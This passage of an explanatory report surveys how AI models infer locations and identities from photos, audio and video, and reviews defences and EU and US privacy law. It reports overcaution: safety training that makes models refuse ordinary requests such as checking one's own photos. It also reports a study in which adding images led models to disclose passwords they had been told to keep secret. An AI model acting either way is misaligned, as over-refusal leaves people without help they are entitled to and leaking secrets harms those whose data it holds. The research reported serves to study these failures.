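Records can also be linked if they repeatedly appear at the same time. *Nowhere to Hide*, a 2020 study by Chris Xiaoxuan Lu and colleagues, used this to connect faces and voices to electronic devices. The system recorded who was present and which device identifiers, such as those that phones send out over wireless networks, appeared nearby. If a face is usually there when a certain phone is, and absent when the phone is, they probably belong to the same person. In two real-world experiments, the method linked more than 70% of the device identifiers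 to people.

A simplified example shows why a few occasions can be enough. Suppose 60 people use the choir's building, and each independently has a 50% chance of coming on any given evening. After ten evenings, the chance that another given person has the same attendance pattern as the hospital worker is 1 in 1,024. The expected number of matches among the other 59 people is about 0.06, so her pattern is probably unique. Choir members who always come on Thursdays are much harder to tell apart, and so are couples who arrive together.

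Unlike the other cases, this requires the observer to have sensors in the same place over time, not just posts. Many phones also change the identifier they send out, which makes matching harder. But the same reasoning applies to posts. If a voice is heard in the background of several people's videos, and one person was present on all those occasions, the voice may be theirs.

### Where a recording was made

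Research on inferring location from sound alone is recent. In *The Sonar Moment*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced what they describe as the first benchmark for testing audio models on this task. It contains 1,444 recordings from 72 countries and territories, including street noise, animals, music and conversation. Volunteers had uploaded the recordings, with coordinates, to a public sound map.

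The best of the 16 models, Gemini 3 Pro, named the right country for 51% of the recordings and the right city for 11%. It placed 19% within 10 km and 7% within 1 km. Half of its guesses were within about 480 km, but some were so far off that the average error was 2,181 km. The best open model had an average error of 4,853 km. Luo and colleagues call this ability "high-precision" in their survey, which seems too strong for a typical error of several hundred kilometres.

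Gemini was much more accurate on recordings with speech, with an average error of 1,548 km, compared with 3,727 km for those without. These were different recordings, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much speech helps, but language is an obvious clue to the country. It can also mislead, since many languages are spoken in several countries. Confusion between such countries was the most common cause of Gemini's errors in a sample that the researchers examined.

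Some of the successful guesses combined several sounds. In a recording from Essaouira in Morocco, Gemini detected the call to prayer, gulls, coastal wind, spoken French and motorcycles in narrow streets. Most other models relied too heavily on the call to prayer and guessed Istanbul or Mumbai. In another clip, several models inferred Stockholm from a mention of travelling towards Uppsala via Arlanda and Knivsta, which they could have done from a transcript alone.

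Most everyday recordings are probably harder to locate, because the researchers kept only recordings with sounds that tend to reveal a location. Judging from the averages, about 71% contained speech. Rain, engines and similar noises are common in real life but made a recording less likely to qualify. The researchers also used an earlier Gemini model's reasoning to decide which sounds were informative, and this may have favoured Gemini models.

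For someone checking a recording, a clearly audible station announcement matters more than general street noise. If the hospital worker's clip includes the name of the next stop, the observer can look it up without a special model.

### What first-person video reveals about the wearer

The I-XRAY project showed that camera glasses can expose strangers, but the footage also contains information about the wearer. *EgoPrivacy* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested what models can infer about a wearer whose face never appears. It used more than 9,000 clips from two collections of everyday activities, which show the same scenes from the wearer's viewpoint and from other cameras.

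The table compares three figures. The first is the accuracy of always choosing the most common group. The second is the best result from a model without extra training. The third is the same model's result when the researchers also gave it third-person videos that a separately trained system had matched to the clip.

| Attribute | Always choosing the most common group | First-person video | With matched third-person video |
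|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 60.74% | 73.15% | 79.48% |
| Race | 54.17% | 65.36% | 67.82% |
| Age group | 79.48% | 79.64% | 81.26% |

The models learned something about gender and race, but their 79.64% accuracy for age is practically the same as always guessing the most common age group (young, middle-aged or senior). Li and colleagues compare their models mainly with random chance, which is 33% for age and makes that result look much more impressive. Annotators assigned the missing labels after watching people in third-person videos, and the dataset uses only two genders and three racial groups.

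The wearer's hands seem to be an important clue. When the researchers examined which parts of the picture influenced a model, hands and other visible body features were particularly influential. Movement also helped, as models that used the order of the frames did better than those that didn't, although going beyond 8 or 16 frames added little.

Identifying the wearer or the place required a model trained on labelled examples. Given one first-person clip, the best trained model's top result was another clip by the same wearer in 81.25% of cases, and one from the same scene in 89.21%. Without that training, the best results were 4.85% for wearers and 28.64% for scenes. The paper's summary states that models can recover identity and scene with 70–80% accuracy without such training, but its results contradict this.

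Matching a first-person clip to third-person footage is the more serious risk, because the second camera may show the wearer's face. The best trained system put a video of the right person first in 50.31% of cases, compared with 0.57% by chance, and found the exact moment in 15.43%. Both collections contain synchronised footage from the two viewpoints, so the surroundings may have helped the system find a match as much as the wearer did. An observer would rarely have synchronised footage to search.

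The system inferred the attribute from the original clip and from each matched video, then combined the answers. The largest improvement for gender was from 63.87% to 78.95%, or 15.08 points, though the paper gives it as 16.08.

A video of someone similar to the wearer is enough to produce this improvement in guessing gender. The top match was the right person only about half the time, but it had the same gender as the wearer in 82.22% of cases and the same race in 82.95%. Treating the matched video as evidence of who the wearer is would be a serious mistake.

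### Sound and picture together

Few studies have measured what sound and picture reveal about a person when a model receives both. HearSay and Gifts test recordings without pictures. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* uses material closer to what people post, but leaves out the sound.

That study used 508 everyday videos that 58 people in China had already published online, half of them shorter than 26 seconds. VLMs inferred the sensitive attributes more accurately than human evaluators did, and the researchers attribute this partly to behaviour that becomes visible over time. The models' explanations were less reliable, because they often cited objects such as phones as evidence even when those objects made the inference less accurate. Someone who hides whatever the model mentions may therefore leave the revealing details visible.

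OmniReasoning shows that models can combine sound and picture to answer general questions about videos, so they can probably also combine them to infer personal information. In the hospital worker's tram clip, for example, the announcement and the sight of her standing up suggest which stop she uses on the way to rehearsal.

A privacy test of such clips would need the five runs suggested for hers, plus a sixth that combines the video with sound from someone else's clip. The transcript matters here because subtitles with the name of the stop would reveal as much as the sound.

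## How to reduce the exposure

If the hospital worker replaced her voice message with a typed joke, nobody could infer her accent from it, but her other posts might still identify her choir. *What Your Posts Reveal* concludes that privacy risk on social media is best judged per user, across all posts and modalities. Inferring most of the leaked facts in its benchmark took more than one post, so someone who checks each post separately would miss them. A careful review therefore covers the whole account, including old captions, the username and the profile picture.

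### Reviewing a whole account

It helps to list clues instead of posts, and to note everywhere each clue appears. Suppose the account contains the cake photo, the text about the ward and the choir, the voice message, and an older photo of sheet music. The neighbourhood appears only in the cake photo, the job only in the text, and the accent only in the voice message. But the text mentions the choir, people are singing in the background of the voice message, and the sheet music hints at the choir too.

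The next step is to find the clue that narrows the search most or connects the account to other records. The choir does both. If one person in 500 sings in a choir that rehearses on Thursdays, this clue is rarer than any of her other clues, and the choir's website may list its members.

The table uses the same town of a million people, where the neighbourhood fits 0.5% of them, the job 1% and the accent 10%. It gives the expected number of other people who fit all the clues, assuming the clues are independent. The changes are cumulative.

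| Change | Clues left | Other people who fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Neighbourhood, job, accent, choir | 0.01 |
| Delete "choir tomorrow" from the text | The same | 0.01 |
| Delete the photo of the sheet music | The same | 0.01 |
| Replace the voice message with a typed joke | Neighbourhood, job | 50 |
| Crop the window out of the cake photo | Job | 10,000 |
| Shorten "night shift on the ward" to "night shift" | Night work, which fits 5% | 50,000 |

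The first two deletions don't help because the singing is still audible in the voice message. Deleting the message as well removes both the accent and the choir as clues. If she had stopped after cropping the photo, about two other people would still match the remaining clues. More people would match if the clues overlapped, as the job and the neighbourhood did in the earlier example.

People can often reduce the exposure enough by shortening a phrase instead of deleting the post. How much they need to cut depends on whom they are worried about. For example, a colleague who already knows which ward someone works on learns nothing new from a clue about it. Editing a post doesn't change any copies that others have already saved.

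After the changes, she should test the account again, giving the model everything that is still visible, with each photo's caption and each video's sound. It is better to ask about particular facts, such as her district, than whether a post is safe, because the models that Tsaprazlis and colleagues tested tended to underestimate the risk from combinations. If the model finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that the account is safe, since the model may have refused to answer or missed something that another model would notice. Testing with an online service also gives the provider a collection of her posts, which she can avoid by running a downloadable model on her own computer.

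Software can automate part of this for text. One model infers personal facts from a passage, those inferences guide a rewrite, and the process repeats. *ReCast* (2026) lists this method, adversarial anonymisation, among existing protections for text and mentions a version for models that run locally. But software that processes only the captions can't detect when an otherwise harmless sentence explains a photo.

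Platforms could warn people before they post, as *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* proposes. A warning system that checks only the new post would probably not flag "choir tomorrow". The platform could check the post together with the rest of the account, but it would then have to profile its users.

### Metadata, covered signs and delayed posts

Removing metadata takes seconds and deletes exact coordinates without changing the picture. Many platforms and phones now do it by default. Removal has little effect on a vision-language model that works from the picture itself, and it doesn't change the caption.

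Covering a sign is also easy, but models can often use other clues. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), one of two teams that published a system called *GeoCloak* in autumn 2026, had the OpenAI model o3 choose the most promising small clue in each of 172 photos, then covered it with a white patch. o3's accuracy fell only from 28.6% to 25.4% for the city and from 13.4% to 9.8% for the street. In one example, o3 still placed a shopping street in Columbus, Ohio, after the researchers had removed the jeweller's shopfront it had mainly relied on.

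Covering all the important text would presumably help more than covering one clue, but in KoreaGEO, covering all of it barely affected o3. Xu and colleagues also tried blurring the clue, with similar results. The blur strength they report is so low that, if it is measured in pixels, the blur would hardly have changed the picture.

Delaying a post hides someone's current location, which matters most to a person worried about burglars or a stalker. The studies of image and voice protection don't measure the effect of a delay, so the case for it rests on reasoning. A delay doesn't hide where a picture was taken, and it hides when only if the caption doesn't reveal the time. If the hospital worker always posts her choir pictures on Friday morning with the words "last night", an observer can still infer that she is out on Thursdays. Irregular delays would hide the routine better if the captions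 don't mention the day.

### Adversarial noise

Adversarial noise is a pattern of small changes to a picture's pixels, calculated to make a model misread the picture. The software that adds the noise has no access to the internals of commercial models, so it calculates the pattern using freely available image encoders and relies on other models making the same mistake.

The noise protects a photo's location only if it is calculated. When Xu and colleagues added random noise, o3 named the right city 32.6% of the time, slightly more often than without it. M-Attack, an established method for calculating the noise, lowered the figure to 7.5%. But 20 volunteers judged only 2.4% of the M-Attack pictures natural, compared with 98.1% of the originals. In the paper's example, M-Attack also shrank a photo from 2048 by 1536 pixels to 224 by 224, so some of the protection may come from lost detail.

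*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* describes the same dilemma for noise in general. Strong noise spoils the picture, and weak noise often doesn't work against a capable model.

In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by making the changes inside a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Their system adds some noise to a photo, then rebuilds it. At each step, it nudges the photo's internal representation towards that of a false location, using a model trained to match photos with coordinates. Other parts of the calculation preserve edges and surfaces. Three human raters gave the results more than 4.85 out of 5 for naturalness.

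The method hides a photo's exact location better than its general area. On photos of private places with people in them, it cut GPT-5's accuracy within 1 km from 19.1% to 2.3%. Accuracy within 25 km fell from 59.3% to 33.2%, so GPT-5 still got close to the right city for a third of the photos. Gemini 2.5 Pro still placed 46.4% within 25 km. The paper says the method beats older ones within 25 km, but one of those, M-Attack, did slightly better against both models. The shifts of more than 2,500 km mentioned in the paper's introduction occurred with only one of the five models, and only on street views.

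Observers can try to remove such noise from a picture. After a standard purification step, GPT-5's average error in locating the most vulnerable photos fell from 194 km to 50 km, compared with 20 km for unprotected originals. Ordinary resizing and compression weakened the protection less, although the share of protected photos that Claude Opus 4.5 placed within 1 km of their true location rose from zero to 10%.

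### Edits that replace location clues

Generative edits change what the photo shows. The system by Xu and colleagues uses an image generator to make three versions of a photo by removing the chosen clue, replacing it or adding a misleading one. It keeps the version that moves o3's guess furthest. The researchers then tested the selected photos on o3 and seven other models.

o3 identified the correct city for 22.1% of pictures when the system always removed the clue, and for 13.2% when the system always added a misleading one. Choosing the best version for each picture lowered this to 9.4%. Adding a misleading clue therefore protects better than removing a clue, at least when the system changes only one thing.

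The second *GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that edits a picture repeatedly. One model lists the location clues and guesses the place. A second model picks a clue that reveals a lot but takes up little of the picture, and has an image generator change it. The system undoes any edit that alters the main objects or the overall look too much. It repeats these steps until the first model no longer names the right country, and adds adversarial noise where a clue, such as the architecture, is too large to edit. In one example, it replaced a Moroccan number plate with a French one and a Moroccan sofa with a European one, which moved the guess from Rabat to Oran in Algeria.

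Wu and colleagues started with 1,779 photos from 108 countries and left out those dominated by world-famous landmarks, because people who post them probably want to show where they are. They tested 11 combinations of models and methods for locating photos. The table shows how often the models identified the right city under each protection. The first three rows are averages over all 11 combinations, and the last two are results for o3, so the two groups aren't directly comparable.

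| Protection | Before | After | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack noise | 41.2% | 24.5% | Picture quality 2.6 out of 5 |
| GeoShield noise, aimed at location clues | 41.2% | 19.7% | Picture quality 2.5 out of 5 |
| Edits and noise, Wu and colleagues | 41.2% | 9.9% | Quality 4.4 out of 5; typically $0.32 and 8.3 minutes |
| White patch over one clue | 28.6% | 25.4% | Visible patch |
| One edit, Xu and colleagues | 28.6% | 9.4% | 85% judged natural; about 75 seconds of image generation on a data-centre chip |

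The diffusion method takes about two minutes per photo on a fast gaming graphics card.

The edits provide most of the protection in Wu and colleagues' system. On one of the four photo collections, accuracy fell from 24.1% to 5.1% with edits alone, to 15.4% with noise alone and to 4.0% with both. At city level, erasing something was the most common final step before the guess became wrong. This is consistent with the weak result for removal in Xu and colleagues' study, because their system stops after one clue, while Wu and colleagues' can go on to the next.

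Editing a photo to hide its location can be less effective against an observer who suspects the editing. When Wu and colleagues told five models to ignore clues that looked manipulated, the models named the right city for 15.9% of the protected photos instead of 11.1%. The same instruction made them slightly less accurate on unedited photos.

The edits also add something false to the photo, which quality scores don't measure. That hardly matters for a cake on a windowsill, but it would for a photo of storm damage or a flat to let. Users of the system by Wu and colleagues also have to enter the true location, and if the system uses online models, those models receive both the location and the original photo. A version built on downloadable models avoids this but gives somewhat weaker protection.

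### What happens when the caption stays

The three image-protection studies gave the model trying to locate a photo only the picture, so none of them tested whether the protection holds up when the photo has a caption. A caption that names the place would reveal the location even if the image were edited perfectly.

Making captions vaguer also reduces exposure. In the tram example, if the woman replaced the tower in the image but kept the remark about line 9, an observer who knows the city would still have only 20 stops to check. The woman would have to change both the image and the remark to bring that number back to 300.

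The tests also leave out a situation many people face, in which the observer already knows their town. Such an observer won't believe a model that places the hospital worker's kitchen in another country, so accuracy at street level or within 1 km matters more for her than accuracy at city level. The diffusion method and Xu and colleagues' edits both lowered accuracy at these finer scales, but the researchers didn't give the models the town first, which would have made the task much easier.

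Other photos cause the same problem. If she edits the tower out of Monday's photo but it appears in one from last year, the observer can use the old photo. The two pictures may also show the same windowsill with different views, which would reveal the edit. An image editor that processes one photo at a time can't prevent this, so she would need to treat every picture of that view the same way.

### Disguising a voice

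Voice anonymisation replaces a speaker's voice with an artificial one. Some systems alter the recording, while others transcribe it and have a synthetic voice read the text.

*The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2024 competition for voice anonymisation systems. The entries had to hide whose voice it was but keep the words and the emotion, which call centres and other users need. Anonymised speech therefore still contains the words, and the organisers point out that spoken content and background sounds need separate protection.

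A system that transcribes the hospital worker's joke and reads the text aloud would remove her accent and the choir's singing, since only the words pass through. A system that changes only her voice might leave the choir audible. With either system, the listener would still hear any mention of the ward. If the recording is part of a video, neither system changes the picture.

Researchers measure this protection by the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a system wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects true matches. At 50%, the observer does no better than guessing. In *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio*, Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's wording still identifies them after their voices have been altered. They used recorded phone calls, pairing calls by the same person on different topics and calls by different people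 on the same topic, so that the topic couldn't help reveal whether the speakers matched.

Replacing speakers' voices with a synthetic one defeated a system that compared voices. A system that compared only the transcripts could still match speakers, and did so more accurately as it received more of their sentences. Aggazzotti and colleagues then had language models paraphrase the transcripts before the synthetic voice read them, which reduced its accuracy to near chance. A small model that runs locally did almost as well as GPT-5, so speakers don't have to send their conversations to a company.

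Paraphrasing changes what people said. On one measure, where identical transcripts score 1, the rewrites scored between 0.58 and 0.74, and models too weak to follow the instructions scored about 0.5. GPT-5 also cut the average utterance from 9.4 to 5.6 tokens. These changes may be acceptable for an anonymous interview, but probably not for a joke, which depends on its wording. Detectors also recognise the synthetic speech easily, so listeners may learn that the speaker is hiding something. The matching test was relatively mild because the system had no anonymised speech to learn from, whereas in the VoicePrivacy challenge the attacker has the same anonymisation software as the user.

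What people say can also distort tests of voice anonymisation. Many of these tests use recordings of volunteers reading audiobooks. *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* (2026) reduced such recordings to the sequence of speech sounds, with no voice or timing. After anonymisation, the equal error rate was still only 32.3%, because each person had read from a distinctive book. Some of the apparent weakness of voice anonymisation therefore comes from the books. However, someone who keeps talking about the same unusual subject could also be identified this way outside a test.

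An anonymisation system's good average result also doesn't show how well it protects a particular person. Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*, examined nearly 5,000 speakers and found that most were either easy or hard to re-identify, with few in between. Which speakers were easy to re-identify changed with the anonymisation system, the attacker's method and the amount of speech. One successful test therefore doesn't show that a person's voice is generally easy to disguise. Posting fewer and shorter recordings at least gives an observer less speech to analyse.

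### When models refuse

Model providers can also protect people by training models to refuse. This requires nothing from the person in the photo, but it works only against observers who use that provider's model, and determined users can get around refusals.

A model's refusal to locate a photo may still reveal a lot. Wang and colleagues found that in over 94% of refusals, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 still described the relevant clues in detail and left out only the final answer.

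Refusals also depend on the task, so a safeguard that works for one kind of request may fail for another. In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models on forms filled with invented personal data. LLaVA-1.5 refused 99% of direct questions about the email address but only 72% of requests for a caption that included it. Its successor, LLaVA-1.6, refused only 46% of the direct questions but 80% of the caption requests.

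Pictures can even weaken the protection of text. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave models private details about several people earlier in a conversation. In the paper's example, these were passwords, with an instruction not to reveal them. The researchers then asked for one person's details, either in text alone or with an image. The unrelated images were noise, blocks of colour and ordinary photos. The table shows how often the models refused:

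| Model | Text only | With an unrelated image | With a related image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 38.0% | 27.9% | 13.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 51.0% | 25.7% | 1.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2) | 100% | 66.8% | 24.0% |

The request depended only on the text, yet all three models refused less often when an image was present. A model that doesn't refuse may still give a wrong answer, but in the paper's example Qwen-VL-Plus revealed the password when the request came with an unrelated picture. The models are old, and newer ones may do better. Tests of an assistant that holds customers' or colleagues' data should still include images, because a text-only test could miss this kind of leak.

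Training can teach a model to refuse requests for personal data from the conversation. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of training the older model LLaVA-1.5 on the same safety data. The model refused 10.3% of these requests when it learned only from good answers, and all of them when it learned from pairs of good and bad answers.

This training also makes models less useful. After the training with pairs, LLaVA-1.5's score on harder reasoning about images fell from 61.3 to 52.9 out of 100. With another training set, made up mostly of refusals, the model scored 82.8 on protecting personal details in pictures, compared with 14.1 with a set that had fewer refusals. But it also began answers with "I'm sorry" when asked to identify the risks in a picture, and scored 67.3 on that task instead of 76.8. A model like this might refuse to help the hospital worker check her own photos.

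### Answering less precisely

A model can also give a less precise answer instead of refusing. It can safely say exactly where a photo of the Eiffel Tower was taken, but even naming the country may reveal too much if the photo shows a stranger's bedroom.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used three levels of location detail in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*. Depending on the photo, the model should give nothing as precise as the country, give the country or city, or name the exact place. People had labelled the right level for each photo.

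The researchers first showed that the models' internal representations contain more information about the right level of detail than their answers do. A simple predictor using a model's internal representation just before it answers chose the right level in 54–59% of cases, whereas the answers themselves matched it in only 28–47%. The new method uses that representation to choose a level. Unless it chooses the middle level, it then adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state while the model writes its answer, which pushes the answer towards less or more detail.

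The table shows the results for 243 test photos, before and after:

| Model | Right level | Too much detail | Too little detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39.9% → 54.1% | 23.0% → 16.9% | 37.0% → 28.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 47.3% → 58.5% | 43.6% → 30.7% | 9.1% → 10.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 38.7% → 54.3% | 40.7% → 28.0% | 20.6% → 17.7% |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 33.0% → 54.1% | 26.2% → 18.8% | 40.8% → 27.1% |

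All four models improved, but they still gave too much detail for 17–31% of the photos. Better judgement about the right level of detail would only partly solve this, because 26–35% of the answers didn't match the correct level even when the models were given it.

Simply instructing a model to respect privacy mostly replaced answers that gave too much detail with answers that gave too little. For Llama, a written privacy policy reduced the share of answers with too much detail from 40.7% to 23.9%, but raised the share with too little from 20.6% to 40.7%. The new method had a smaller drawback. The models' scores on general questions about images fell by less than three points in 11 of 12 tests, and by 4.3 points in the other.

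The method assesses each picture separately, so a model using it can answer appropriately every time and still expose someone. Suppose an observer uploads the hospital worker's kitchen photo, which shows a church tower through the window. The model declines to locate the photo because it shows a private home. The observer then uploads a tourist's photo of the same tower. The model names the church because it is a public landmark, and the observer now knows which church is outside her window.

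## Who can use these inferences and what the law covers

The person who finds the hospital worker's church could be a curious tourist or a former partner she moved away from. Both make the same inference, but they start with different knowledge, could do different harm, and are subject to different rules.

### Strangers, partners, fraudsters, employers and police

A stranger usually has only public material, but that can be enough to find where someone lives. In 2019, Japanese police arrested a man accused of stalking and assaulting a pop singer. He told them he had used Street View to recognise her station from the reflection in her eyes in a selfie, and had studied the curtains and daylight in her videos to work out where in the building she lived. He did this by hand, so the case is evidence that combining clues can lead to violence, but it doesn't show how much VLMs add to the danger.

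A man looking for a former partner who has moved already knows her name, face, voice and friends, and needs only her new address. A single photo of a tram stop near her home may be enough to work it out. Known cases of people monitoring their partners mostly involve shared passwords, tracking devices and spyware. The fear that abusers will use VLMs or a feature like Meta's NameTag is reasonable, but it is based more on what the tools can do than on recorded cases.

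Fraudsters can use personal details to make a message believable. In a 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues, an AI system researched people online and then wrote emails to them. Of the people who received these emails, 54% clicked a link, compared with 12% of those who received generic emails. The recipients were volunteers and lost no money, and the experiment didn't test what photos or recordings contributed.

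Employers already know who an applicant is from the name and CV, so the documented harm is discrimination based on what else they find. Acquisti and Fong (2020) sent US employers applications from invented candidates with social media profiles. In Republican-leaning areas, employers invited the Muslim candidate to interviews less often than the Christian one. Those profiles showed the candidates' religion, but a model might also infer it for applicants who never mention it.

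Police have face databases, legal powers and tools such as Raven. The wrongful arrests in Florida and Kentucky that followed face matches are among the clearest documented harms. Police can also use commercial data. *It Is Time to Ban the Sale of Precise Geolocation* (Uren, 2026) discusses Webloc, an American surveillance system built on location data from advertising. Such data can reveal a person's routine without any inference from posts. The press freedom group CPJ cites a June 2026 study that found "significant legal gaps and ambiguities" in how European and US law governs commercially sourced data. CPJ is particularly worried that governments will use this data to find out whom reporters meet.

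### What the AI provider holds

An AI provider may have a user's photos, chats and voice recordings in one account, along with an email address and payment details. The account already links these records to one user, so the provider doesn't have to match them or narrow down a list of candidates. The provider may also hold material about people who never signed up, such as a colleague in an uploaded group photo.

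*Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a chatbot can retain personal information. A model can memorise parts of its training data in its parameters, where nobody can look up or delete a single fact. A memory feature instead saves notes from a user's conversations and adds them to later ones. Users can usually inspect and delete those notes. If the hospital worker asks a chatbot to check her posts, its memory might keep her district and shift pattern long after she has deleted the photos.

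In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT leaked the titles of some users' stored conversations to other users. In December 2025, Meta began profiling people from their text and voice conversations with its AI assistant to choose which posts and advertisements to show them, though not in the EU. It said it wouldn't use topics such as health or religion for advertising. Neither case proves that a provider has harmed someone by inferring a new fact from their photos, chats and voice together, but outsiders would find such harm hard to detect.

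### Legitimate uses

Journalists use the same reasoning to verify footage. In 2018, BBC Africa Eye investigated a video of soldiers killing two women and two children, which Cameroon's government had dismissed as fake. The reporters matched the mountain ridge in the background to a place in northern Cameroon, then used buildings and shadows to date the killings. In 2020, a Cameroonian court sentenced four soldiers to ten years in prison.

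Europol publishes details from the backgrounds of child abuse images, such as a shopping bag or a hotel carpet, and asks the public where these objects come from. Trace Labs, a Canadian non-profit, organises volunteers who search public sources for information about missing people and pass what they find to the police. Giving the information to the person trying to find someone would be riskier, because some missing people are hiding from the person looking for them.

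A model that refused every question about location would obstruct useful work. But a provider can't tell from a photo of a street whether the user is a reporter or a stalker, and a user can easily lie about their purpose.

### Privacy International's report

*Nowhere to Hide?*, published on 25 February 2026 by the London-based campaign group Privacy International, examines what VLMs can infer about where a photo was taken. It came out of a project with the University of Southampton, University College London and Queensland University of Technology, funded mainly by the UK's AI Security Institute.

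The report draws on tests by Grainge and colleagues, in which vision-language models (VLMs) were much better at locating images resembling social media posts than generic street views. The results support the report's warning that removing GPS data doesn't hide where a photo was taken, but its statement that VLMs can locate "any given photo" is too broad.

Privacy International lists a dozen kinds of risk, which fall into three groups:

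- **Using a model on someone's photos:** identification and re-identification, tracking, threats to women, authoritarian surveillance, commercial exploitation, and tools that serve both good and harmful purposes.
- **Extracting personal data from the model itself:** risks from training data and model releases, memorisation and leaks, finding out whether someone's data was in the training set, and reconstructing that data.
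- **Wider effects:** biased data, and psychological and social harm. For example, people may stop attending protests if any picture of the crowd can place them there.

The tests measured only how well models locate images. They didn't measure how often stalkers, police or companies use this ability, or what happens to the people they find, so the list describes plausible harms. The main recommendation is sensible but general: common approaches to risk assessment, mitigation and governance, along with clearer accountability for VLMs. An assessment that tests one photo at a time would miss many leaks from captions and older posts.

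### When scattered facts count as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, which Article 4(1) defines as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Someone can be identifiable indirectly, through a combination of facts. Under Recital 26, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the data holder or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify them, considering the cost, the time and the available technology.

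A pseudonymous account can therefore contain personal data even if no post includes a name. If the hospital worker's posts leave five candidates and a choir's website would narrow them to one, she is probably identifiable. The definition also covers more data as identification gets cheaper, because it is harder to argue that nobody would try to identify someone when Lermen and colleagues' agent can run the search for $1 to $4.

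The same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another, as the EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 (case C-413/23 P). An EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which didn't have the key. The court held that such comments are personal data for a recipient only if the recipient can reasonably identify the people who wrote them. The agency could identify them, so it had to tell them who would receive their data, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify them too.

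Removing names from multimodal data may not be enough to put a recipient outside the GDPR. A company that receives unnamed photos and captions can search the web for matching pictures, which Deloitte could hardly do with the coded comments it received about a bank.

The rules also depend on who is looking:

| Who combines the data | Main EU rules |
|---|---|
| A stranger or former partner, privately | Often outside the GDPR, which exempts purely personal activity; laws on stalking and harassment may apply |
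| The same person, publishing the result online | The GDPR and often criminal law |
| A fraudster | The GDPR and criminal law, if anyone can find the fraudster |
| An employer | The GDPR, employment law and discrimination law |
| Police | A separate data-protection directive and national law |
| An AI provider | The GDPR and the AI Act |

Data-protection law exempts personal activity, so looking someone up in private might not violate it until the observer acts on what they find. The exemption doesn't cover the company that supplies the tool.

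### Sensitive facts that nobody stated

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to data revealing health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other characteristics. Organisations may use this data only with explicit consent or under another listed exception.

In case C-184/20, decided in 2022, the Court of Justice considered whether sensitive data includes facts that can only be deduced. A Lithuanian law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published parts of the declarations online, which could include the name of a spouse or partner. The court ruled that publishing this name counts as processing sensitive data, because readers can deduce the official's sexual orientation. This resembles the earlier example of the train and the caption, because neither partner's name alone reveals whether the couple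 is of the same sex.

In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the court added that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. A company can therefore still face a legal problem when a model it uses wrongly infers an illness from a photo of a clinic.

This reading protects people well but is hard to apply. If the hospital worker's choir sings in a church, a photo of a rehearsal might reveal her religion or only that she likes singing. If every such possibility made a photo sensitive, almost any large collection of photos would fall under Article 9. An ordinary portrait doesn't count as biometric data until someone processes it with technology that can identify the person.

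### US biometric and privacy laws

In the US, protection depends heavily on the state and the kind of data. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires private companies and individuals to get written consent before collecting someone's voiceprint or a scan of their face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless one, though a 2024 amendment limits repeated claims. The law doesn't apply to state and local government, including the police. It could cover a face search for the hospital worker, but not an inference about her district from a tram stop or about her origins from her accent. Texas and Washington also have biometric laws, but individuals can't sue under them.

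California's consumer privacy law covers information that a business could reasonably link to a consumer or household, and inferences used to build a profile. In 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see the inferences a business has made about them, including those drawn from public sources. But the law applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, and it excludes much publicly available information itself.

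The law also treats precise location as sensitive, but defines it as data derived from a device. GPS coordinates clearly qualify, but a model's guess based on a church tower in a photo may not, even if it is equally precise. Uren recommends banning the sale of precise location data. The ban would need to cover inferred locations too, or companies could sell those instead.

### The proposed EU changes

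In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. One would have changed Article 4(1) so that information wasn't necessarily personal for one organisation just because another could identify the person. The Commission presented this as reflecting the ruling on the Single Resolution Board, according to IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, objected that it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

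A company holding scattered clues, such as a set of unnamed posts, could have argued that they weren't personal data because it couldn't identify who wrote them, even if a customer with a face search engine could.

A compromise text of February 2026 removed the change, and the May draft described in Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) also omitted it. The member states agreed their position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They kept the existing definition and added wording on pseudonymised data, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026).

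The privacy campaign group noyb says in *AI* (2026) that the agreed text would generally let companies use personal data "in the context of AI" without consent, including old chats and social media posts. People would keep a right to object, which noyb considers inadequate because the GDPR already provides it. White describes the same provisions more neutrally, as clarifications of the legal basis that still require safeguards.

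According to a Council of the EU paper, the Commission also proposed an exception to Article 9 for AI developers who end up with sensitive data they didn't intend to process. The exception would matter a great deal for photo collections, because photos often have sensitive details in the background.

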